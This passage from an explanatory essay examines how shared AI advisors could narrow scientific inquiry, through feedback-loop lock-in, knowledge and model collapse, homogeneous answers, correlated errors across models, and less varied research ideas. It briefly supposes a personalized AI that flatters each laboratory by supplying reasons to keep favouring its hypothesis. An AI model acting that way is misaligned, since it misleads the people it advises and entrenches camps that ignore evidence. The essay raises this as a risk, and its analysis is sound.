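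Still, a more realistic model wouldn't necessarily make AI look worse. If scores were noisy or slow to arrive, teams that explored alone or copied their neighbours would make mistakes too, and an AI that had seen many teams' results might help them avoid some of those mistakes. These simulations don't show which effect would be larger.

The teams also have only a current set of decisions and an accurate score for it, not beliefs that could be false. They never misread the evidence or give up on an option because of bad luck, so the kind of lock-in found in Zollman's model can't arise. A personalized AI can't flatter its users in these simulations either. A real one might learn that a laboratory favours hypothesis A and give it reasons to go on favouring A, while doing the same for supporters of B. Such an AI would keep the field diverse, but it could produce entrenched camps that ignore each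 other's evidence. For this reason, Fazelpour and colleagues warn against treating their results as an endorsement of personalization.

Another assumption, that the teams start with random decisions, probably exaggerates what a community loses. Any two teams initially differ on about half of their decisions, whereas real laboratories share textbooks, supervisors and equipment suppliers, and would have less diversity for an AI to remove. But the teams begin their work before they first consult the AI. If the hundred laboratories asked it which hypothesis to pursue before they did anything else, their circumstances would be much the same, and the AI would have little basis for personalizing its advice.

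Finally, modularity is hard to judge in a real field, and it can change. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that people often make problems separable, for instance through standard protocols that let one laboratory's analysis work on another's samples. The choice of statistical software may be fairly independent of a laboratory's other decisions, in which case uniform advice about it could be useful. Choosing between hypotheses A and B, however, affects which samples, instruments and specialists a laboratory needs, so it looks much more like the problems on which uniform advice failed.

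## Advisors that learn from the people they advise

In those simulations, the AI's advice depends on how well each team's solution scores, so it doesn't become more convincing just because many teams follow it. Real AI models lack this protection because developers train each new version partly on recent text, some of which reflects what people learned from the previous version.

Suppose ninety-five of the hundred laboratories have taken a model's advice to work on hypothesis A. If B is correct, the field has converged prematurely, but it could still recover if the model's next version recommended B. However, that version learns from papers published in the meantime, most of which are about A. If its training in effect treats those papers as a sign that experts favour A, it will recommend A more firmly, even though the laboratories chose A on the model's earlier advice.

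Premature convergence is agreeing too early, while lock-in is being unable to reverse an agreement. In Zollman's model, lock-in happens because people stop testing the better option. With an advisor that learns from its users, lock-in can happen even while they keep collecting good evidence, because repeated opinions outweigh the new evidence.

### Counting the same trials twice

Suppose two scientists want to know what percentage of patients recover on a drug. The true figure is 50. They run trials of the same size and get 56 and 60. An AI model learns both results and reports their average, 58, with the weight of two trials, which is correct so far.

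Each scientist then runs a second trial and gets 50. Each combines their own two trials with the AI's estimate, which they treat as two more independent trials. But that estimate already includes their own first trial, so they count it twice. The next version of the AI learns both scientists' opinions, each of which appears to be based on four trials. It reports 56 with the weight of eight trials, but only four have taken place, and their average is 54.

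The table continues the example, with every later trial also giving exactly 50.

| Round | Trials so far | Average of all trials | AI's estimate | Apparent weight of the estimate, in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 22 |
| 5 | 10 | 51.6 | 54.4 | 114 |
| 10 | 20 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 4,072 |

The AI's estimate never falls below 54. In the long run, half of it comes from the first round of trials, a quarter from the second, an eighth from the third, and so on. However many trials the scientists run, the estimate is only about as accurate as an average of six trials, though it appears to be based on thousands. Either scientist could get closer to the truth by averaging their own trials and ignoring the AI.

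### The lock-in hypothesis

This example simplifies a model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). In that model, one AI and any number of people estimate an unknown quantity, which they measure repeatedly with random error. The people don't talk to one another. The AI combines their current beliefs and reports the result to everyone, and each person combines the report with their own measurements.

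Two numbers describe trust. The first, λ₁, is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and the second, λ₂, is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, while 0.5 means treating a hundred measurements' worth of confidence as fifty. With N − 1 people and one AI, Qiu and colleagues proved that the group's combined beliefs never settle on the truth if

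(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and that they do settle on it otherwise.

The product on the left is the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence. In the example it is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. If the factor is above 1, the old evidence eventually outweighs new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate, and the chance errors in the earliest measurements never average out. With a factor below 1, the repeated evidence fades. If the two scientists had given the AI's estimate a quarter of its apparent weight, the factor would have been 0.5, and after ten rounds the estimate would have been 50.9, almost the same as the average of all the trials. The general theorem covers any pattern of trust. It represents everyone's trust in everyone else as a matrix, and the test is whether repeatedly multiplying by that matrix makes numbers grow or shrink.

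With a hundred people, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. That threshold seems low, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI treated its hundred users as a single source, its trust in each user (λ₁) would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

In the theorem, a belief is "false" if it isn't exactly right. If a hundred scientists trusted the AI fully and it took their beliefs at face value, they would learn almost nothing after the first round, but the average of that round's hundred measurements might be close to the truth. The danger is greater when early results share a flaw, such as an unsuitable tissue stain, because better methods would come too late to change the group's belief.

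How quickly an AI advisor learns from people's beliefs also affects whether it helps them. Acemoglu and colleagues model an AI that pools the beliefs of a majority and a minority, each of which listens mainly to its own members. If the AI absorbs current beliefs quickly, it feeds the majority's excessive influence back to everyone. The researchers proved that above a certain speed, practically no way of weighting the two groups improves learning across the whole range of conditions they consider, while below it some ways do. A fast AI could still help a particular community, because improving learning across that whole range is a demanding standard.

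### Simulated users and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model play 100 people with opinions on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. On all four questions, opinions started out widely spread and ended up clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

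The simulated people received no new evidence, and their instructions specified how much to trust the authority. The result shows how copies of a language model behave under those instructions, and people may behave differently.

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with general ones at the top. They counted people's messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random usually lay far apart in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

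On this measure, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of one of these models, and the trend turned downward at all three. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed, though one trended upward after the last switch. Among the heaviest users, all six analyses linked version updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

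Comparing trends just before and after a switch helps rule out gradual changes, such as the arrival of new kinds of users. It can't rule out other changes that happened on the same day, including changes to the model itself. A new version might refuse more requests or be better at different tasks, and people might then ask about different things even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. To isolate the loop, a developer would have to compare two versions that differed only in whether they had learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments.

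The records also show which subjects people raised, not what they believed. A hundred people who all ask about abortion law may hold different views on it. The falls in diversity are consistent with the lock-in hypothesis but weak evidence for it.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who choose between several models, each of which adjusts to feedback from its own audience. If the audiences differ politically, the models can drift apart rather than reach a single consensus.

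### Cheap summaries and neglected knowledge

People can also lose sight of unusual ideas because common ones are easier to get. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can each pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or take no sample. The hundred most recent samples make up public knowledge.

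People earn more the closer their sample brings public knowledge to the true curve, so rare ideas become more valuable when others neglect them. Nobody knows a sample's value in advance, but people learn from earlier rounds how much each kind of sample has been worth, so they can correct the problem if they notice it in time.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20% discount, and 0.40 with a 50% discount. The last gap is more than four times the first. (Peterson reports 3.2 times, which doesn't match these figures.) The gap was smaller when people updated their estimates of each kind of sample's value faster.

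Every ten rounds, a new generation replaces the existing population and takes the public knowledge it inherits to be the full range of what there is to know. The newcomers search only within that range, so it can shrink further. Without this turnover, public knowledge still lost much of its tails, but the loss did not get worse over time. Peterson suggests that layers of AI use could have the same effect as generations, for example when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI.

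Scientific fields have some protection because old papers remain in libraries, but this helps only if someone thinks the archive is worth searching. The 1940 warning about tissue stains was in print throughout the decades when few people looked for bacteria in ulcer patients.

Peterson's main figures also assume an AI that never returns anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which would exclude about 45% of cases on a normal curve. When the AI's range extended to two standard deviations, it did little harm, so the size of the effect depends on how varied real models' answers are.

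### Who keeps up the shared knowledge

Much of what AI models learn comes from people who worked something out and wrote it down. In 2026, economists published several models of what happens if AI removes the reason to do that work. For example, a programmer who spends a day fixing a rare bug in their own software may also post the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites research showing that activity on the site fell as programmers turned to AI.

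In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A doctor, for example, needs to understand diseases as well as the patient's symptoms. People study only to improve their own decisions, but studying produces both kinds of knowledge, and the general knowledge they add benefits everyone later. The AI gives accurate advice about each person's circumstances, so people study less. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and less new knowledge replaces it.

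How bad this gets depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut back their studying when its rewards fall by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, a more accurate AI leaves society with less general knowledge, but the amount settles above zero. If it is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and a sufficiently accurate AI causes this collapse from any starting point.

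The threshold comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people choose to make. When general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed is proportional to the square of the amount, so half as much knowledge needs a quarter of the effort. The effort people choose is proportional to the amount raised to the power of half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, halving the knowledge halves their effort, which is more than enough for the knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and the decline continues.

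Welfare in this model first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls, so the model's creators consider making the advice deliberately less precise. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that politics and competition between AI companies make this mostly unrealistic, and that the model's creators don't measure the elasticity on which their main result depends. It also doubts the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. This objection seems strong, because AI has already produced new results in mathematics. In an extension of the model where AI produces some general knowledge, collapse leaves a reduced amount of that knowledge instead of none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability.

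Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study a different harm: the loss of variety and accuracy in an AI model that learns from earlier models' output, known as model collapse. They imagine people working in pairs, each of whom can do their share of the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. The more people use AI, the worse its work becomes.

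In an example with Baumann and colleagues' figures, using AI saves a person 0.5 units of effort, and everyone would do the work themselves without AI. Half of them end up using AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. By then the AI's work has worsened so much that a person does no better by using it than by doing the work themselves, but everyone's partner now contributes less on average. Baumann and colleagues proved that welfare always falls when people would do a task without AI and some still do it themselves after AI arrives. Welfare rises for tasks that nobody would do without AI.

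AI models have improved greatly since 2022 even as AI-written text has spread, so any such damage has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that a market could undervalue human learning even without any decline in AI. Buyers may stop paying extra for work based on years of study if they can't easily distinguish it from an AI's output.

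These economic models are mainly about how much people know, and a community can lose knowledge without its members becoming more alike. The models are relevant to a shared advisor mostly because people who stop studying also stop forming the independent judgments that could correct the advisor.

### What could break the loop

Advice can get back into AI models by several routes. According to Baumann and colleagues, AI-generated content is now common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, so future models will learn from a mixture of human and AI writing. Conversations are another route. In late 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms allowed the companies to train on users' chats unless users opted out. The terms don't show how much the chats influence a model's factual beliefs, as opposed to its conversational style.

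A loop can form even without retraining. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups of identical AI models in which earlier recommendations accumulated and influenced later ones. The groups were prone to herding even though the models never changed.

*A Tale of Tails* (2024) found that mixing even a small amount of original human data into AI-generated training data reduces the damage from model collapse. But in Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in happens even though new measurements arrive in every round, because people and the AI treat repeated opinions as further measurements. New experiments can therefore break this feedback loop only if someone counts the experiments separately from the opinions about them.

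Training a model to track where reports come from may help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this in a simulated loop where AI reports and people's repetitions of them added no new evidence. The training reduced the resulting drift and errors by an average of 65% to 77% in one family of models and 79% to 91% in another. The simulation had a record of each report's source, but a scientist who gets an idea from a chatbot may not mention it in the paper.

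For the same reason, letting a model search the web doesn't guarantee independent information. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. A model that later finds the article is reading its own answer in someone else's words. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it.

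Checking answers against the world is more promising. In Rogers' paradox, a long-known puzzle in anthropology, copying others is easier than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the copied knowledge still works, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also copy an AI that follows the population's average. The paradox remained when the AI was added, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

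This remedy works only when people can notice the failures. A programmer finds out within minutes that a suggested fix doesn't work, and a proof checker rejects a false proof however many people believe it. The hundred laboratories may wait years for a clear failure of hypothesis A. Until then, the best protection against lock-in is probably the evidence from the five laboratories working on B, if the next version of the advisor and its users judge that evidence by its quality and not by how few papers report it.

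## How similar the answers of language models are

Most of the models discussed so far assume that an advisor gives everyone much the same answer (premise 2). This premise involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: how much one language model's answers vary when people repeat a question, how much answers vary between language models, and how many of the valid answers a user sees.

Suppose the disease that the hundred laboratories study has five plausible causes, A to E. If one company's model always recommends A and another's always recommends B, a laboratory can get a different answer only by switching companies. If both models recommend A half the time and B half the time, the answers vary, but switching companies doesn't change the odds of getting either one. In both cases, neither model ever recommends C, D or E to any laboratory.

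### Asking one model repeatedly

A model with varied answers could spread the laboratories across hypotheses without any planning. If it rated A as 60% likely and B as 40% likely, and recommended them in those proportions, about forty of the hundred laboratories would work on B. Models seem to be bad at varying their answers in proportion to probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests with seven sets of probabilities, in which a model gave a single answer in over 94% of calls. An advisor like this could give the correct odds when asked and still recommend A to all hundred laboratories.

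The best-known evidence on open-ended questions comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests based on real conversations with a chatbot. It compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar lists. On this measure of similarity, identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

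Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains even by this stricter comparison. Judging how unusual it is would require a matching set of human answers, which neither team collected.

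The two teams also disagree about how models respond when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, though in a later version of their paper they say only that two regions stand out on a chart. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 750 answers from 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of them, but they also found many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve subjects they tried.

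In the example of the hundred laboratories, the rare answers matter most. If 80 laboratories got answer A and the other 20 got various other answers, the field would still be testing those alternatives, and that might be enough.

### What training does to the range of answers

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports Fortier and colleagues' view that the later stages of training amplify sameness. The study compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two models whose training is openly documented, after each of these stages. The average distance between their answers (0 would mean identical embeddings) was 0.252 when the models had learned only from example answers, and 0.172 after they were trained to prefer highly rated answers. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced it only slightly further, to 0.164.

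Jiang and colleagues' work suggests one reason why training on ratings makes answers more alike. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that people often considered quite different answers about equally good. Developers usually train models with a reward model, a program that predicts such ratings, and the reward models they tested matched human ratings less well for such answers. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer every time. This mechanism is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure its effect by training models with and without the flaw.

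Developers intend some of the narrowing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that training should make answers more accurate, less toxic and closer to what the user asked for, and each of these goals excludes some answers. A model that stopped recommending a refuted hypothesis would give less varied answers, and its users would be better off.

### Comparing different models

Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to advertise a phone case, they used several of the same phrases. Two other models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth, though both came from the same company, Alibaba.

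But a high similarity score doesn't show that two answers agree. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the statements that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and that he is not score 0.94. Two answers that recommend hypotheses A and B in similar terms could easily score above 0.8 as well, even though which hypothesis they recommend is what matters most to the laboratories.

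Qiu, Hu and colleagues therefore compared answers in 25 ways, from the claims they make to their length and punctuation. They asked each of 18 models the same 279 questions at least 30 times. For each measure, they calculated a score that would be 1 if different models' answers were as similar as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they were as different as randomly paired answers, which were mostly to different questions.

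| What the measure compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.341 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |

Models mostly gave similar content in different words, but the top score is open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. The average distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models, and 0.895 between random pairs. Answers from different models were thus about 74% further apart than answers from the same model. The score is high largely because answers to unrelated questions are much further apart still.

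The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found that answers to open-ended requests became less diverse over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues studied five families of models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that the distance between models fell 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose 9.6% when they compared content sentence by sentence. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed individual models becoming more repetitive, while 14 of 21 showed different models becoming less similar to each other.

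The sentence-by-sentence measure is probably the better measure of how similar the ideas are, because it matched people's judgments of meaning more closely (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings). Even so, the largest increases were in features such as closing phrases, which don't affect which hypothesis a laboratory pursues. Most of the models were also small ones that anyone can download, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

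### Counting the claims that users see

Wright and colleagues varied their questions, as ordinary users do, by inserting each of 155 topics into 200 request templates taken from real conversations. Some topics were general and others were tied to 12 countries. They gave the resulting requests to 27 models released between 2023 and 2025 by Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, then used a language model to split the answers into about 70 million separate claims.

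To find out how many of these were distinct, a program compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones and grouped two claims together if each implied the other. This keeps "Shannon is" and "Shannon is not" apart. Wright and colleagues then calculated a number that ecologists use for the diversity of species. If p is the share of claims that belong to a group, the number is

exp(−Σ p ln p)

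with the sum taken over all groups. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the diversity is only about 1.2, because a reader would almost always meet the same claim.

In three of the four families, newer models were generally more diverse than older ones. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the text of the top 40 results of a plain Google search for the topic scored 3,110. (Wright and colleagues describe GPT-5 as at least 18.6% less diverse than search, but its score is 15.7% lower. The search score is about 18.6% higher than GPT-5's.) The search score is an underestimate, because many claims appeared only once on the web pages, so the sample must have missed many others. However, few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the comparison is between what a community could find in each way, not what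 one person does find.

Newer models give more diverse claims here, whereas Qiu, Hu and colleagues found them more repetitive. The two results are compatible, since a model can give nearly the same answer whenever someone repeats a question and still respond differently to 200 different requests. If models behave this way, tests that repeat one prompt exaggerate how similar the answers would be if a hundred laboratories each asked in their own words.

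Larger models gave less diverse answers. On average, small models scored 219 points more than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 points less. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same few claims. Small models may also score higher because they make more false claims, which the method counts along with true ones.

Giving models passages from web pages raised the diversity of their answers by about 657 points, from an average of 940. The gain was larger for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those about other countries. The searches ran from the United States, and diversity rose more for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). Retrieval can therefore add only the variety that its sources contain. For five of the eight countries where Wright and colleagues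 could compare Wikipedia editions, the models' claims covered the English edition better than the local one.

Kirsten and colleagues counted valid answers more directly by asking ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession. In ten answers to the same request, a model typically named two to four different people. Together, the models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. Asking for several names at once, or repeatedly asking for someone else, produced noticeably more names. But some models then began to invent people or name unsuitable ones, which made up 71% of the names from one older model.

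No such list exists for the causes of an unexplained disease, so a laboratory can ask the model for alternatives to A but can't tell how many plausible ones the model has left out.

### Shared mistakes

Similar answers do the most harm when they are wrong, and on multiple-choice tests different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the results of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where guessing would give 13%.

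Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that competition may not keep advisors independent, because as companies improve their models, those models could end up failing on the same questions.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs for the same job. They simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, because the applicants were unsuitable for the job.

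More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

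Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of this. If three judges made independent errors but ten of the 400 reference answers were wrong, all three would appear to fail on those ten. At their level of accuracy, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3. Such mistakes are a less likely explanation for Hossain and colleagues' second test, on safety, where the same three models differed from the reference answers 29% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. But it is partly a matter of opinion which of two answers is safer, so some of those differences may not be errors.

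The format of the question also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of the 67 models it covered got wrong, but it did find some open-ended problems in mathematics and programming that they all failed. It also found that more science questions were missed by every model when the same questions were asked without options. Among 67 models, a few will probably pick the right option by luck, so the open-ended results are a better guide to research, where nobody supplies a list of options.

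### Simulated philosophers

A researcher may also ask a model what the experts think, and the answer can make a field look more settled than it is. Shi and Haupt tested this in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026), using the views that 277 professional philosophers had published in an online survey of 100 questions. They gave seven models each philosopher's specialism and education and asked how that person would answer. On the average question, the real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times as much variance as the simulated ones.

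The models also relied on stereotypes. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The models put the difference at 69 points on average. When Shi and Haupt trained one of the models on real survey answers using a preference method, it reproduced the links between questions better, but it gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions, up from 7.

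Part of the lost disagreement probably comes from the method. If 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, the best guess about each of them is that they accept it, and a list of such guesses will show complete agreement. Shi and Haupt also used a setting that removes randomness from the models' answers, and the real philosophers had left 81% of the survey blank. Asking a model how philosophers divide on a question might give a more accurate picture than asking about each philosopher separately.

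Other results are mixed. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated physicists and philosophers of science gave each answer about as often as real ones, with an average difference of 8% to 9%. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists and found that the models did worse on questions that divided the panel. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that when the philosopher David Freeborn asked models for their own views, they often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Models seem least reliable about expert opinion where experts disagree, which is also where researchers most need to know that there are alternatives.

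### Whether switching vendors restores independence

If the hundred laboratories used models from several companies, they would get more varied advice. Kirsten and colleagues found that different models tend to give different valid answers, and Wright and colleagues found large differences in how often models' answers included particular claims. But models that give different valid answers may still be wrong on the same questions.

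Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's own models. At 0.42, however many such models someone consulted, they would count as fewer than two and a half independent ones. The errors of leading models were much less correlated with those of small, freely available models, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time.

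The table shows what these figures would mean for someone who checks one advisor against another on a question with two possible answers. It assumes a leading model is wrong 10% of the time.

| Second advisor | Also wrong when the first is wrong | How often the two disagree | First is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 48% | 10% | 50% |
| Small open model | 44% | 35% | 16% |
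| Equally accurate, fully independent | 10% | 18% | 50% |

Asking a second leading model is worthwhile because it would catch about half of the first one's mistakes, but an independent advisor of the same quality would catch nine in ten. The small model catches slightly more than the second leading model but raises many false alarms. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on general questions, though the three best models alone reached 93.3%. On the safety questions, the combined group did best, with 71.3%.

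Models that start with different views may also come to agree if they confer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes passing messages between GPT-5, which argued that there are objective moral facts, and Claude Opus 4.1, which denied it. Claude eventually conceded. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave groups of AI agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not indicate that they were right.

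Groups of AI agents can produce more diverse ideas when their models come from different companies, but not always. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups using models from one company with groups using models from three. Using three companies increased the diversity of ideas by 34% and 15% in two kinds of group where some members had more authority than others, but made little difference where all members were equal.

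These tests used questions with known answers or simple creative tasks. Nobody has measured how often leading models would recommend the same wrong hypothesis about an unexplained disease. Judging from the available evidence, using several companies' models would probably give the laboratories some protection, but much less than one would expect from the number of companies.

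## How varied AI-generated research ideas and analyses are

A researcher who brings an AI model an unsolved problem might get more varied answers than someone who asks it for a metaphor. The researcher supplies a specific puzzle, and often data, and newer models can reason at length before they answer. Several studies from 2026 test premise 2 on research requests, some for hypotheses and some for data analyses. Their results are more favourable to AI than those for everyday questions, but they are mixed.

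### Hypotheses for scientists' own puzzles

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, used 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post before formal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each one, an AI model separated the authors' hypotheses from the puzzle that prompted them. Bao and colleagues gave the puzzles to 26 language models from eight providers and asked for as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed. They then sent each paper's authors five of the AI-generated hypotheses and asked them to rate each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings in total.

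Models that answer without extended reasoning proposed hypotheses much like one another's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, proposed more varied hypotheses, and their diversity didn't differ significantly from the human authors'. Some of these comparisons measured each hypothesis's position relative to its puzzle. This should reduce the effect of a shared subject, which Schaeffer and colleagues warned about.

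In the human benchmark, only one group of authors had answered each puzzle, because each came from one paper. The study therefore can't show whether a hundred laboratories' answers to the same puzzle would have varied more than a hundred answers from a reasoning model.

All the models, including one that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses far less often than the authors did. A null hypothesis here is the claim that an expected effect is absent, for instance that cause A makes no difference to the disease. The authors rarely proposed them either, and some who did may have been guided by preliminary results. Still, the gap is worrying for a field in which ninety-five laboratories work on A, because someone there needs to ask whether A matters at all. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this tendency from the literature, which seldom reports what researchers have ruled out.

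The ratings suggest that a field could narrow even with a varied supply of ideas, because scientists may pick the familiar ones. Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis was about two and a half times as strongly related to how probable they thought it was as to how novel they found it, and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. AI judges would be a poor substitute for the scientists. Their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings and clustered in the upper middle of the scale, so the AI judges rarely rejected anything.

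### Ideas from research agents

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found less variety. They studied research agents, systems in which a language model searches the literature, proposes an idea and usually criticises and revises it. Each agent received five related papers and instructions to propose something new. Five agent designs and five language models produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas.

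The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between two human papers, a difference of 7.5%. Ideas from two different language models were 0.570 apart, so using different models closed only part of the gap. AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (0.322) than later human papers that cited them were (0.410). Four of the five models were fairly small, but size doesn't seem to explain the result, because the largest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

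The gap may come partly from how the studies were set up. An idea that draws on five related papers will probably fall somewhere between them, while human researchers could start anywhere. Bao and colleagues also gave the models a question to answer, whereas Tang and Yang's agents had to find the question first. In the OpenAI study of scientists' messages, people more often brought their own idea or question than asked for one, so the more encouraging result, from Bao and colleagues, describes the more common use. Tang and Yang's result is closer to what happens when a laboratory lets AI choose its projects.

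An evaluation that scored ideas one at a time would miss both studies' findings. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each score as novel against the literature and still follow a few templates.

### Papers published since ChatGPT

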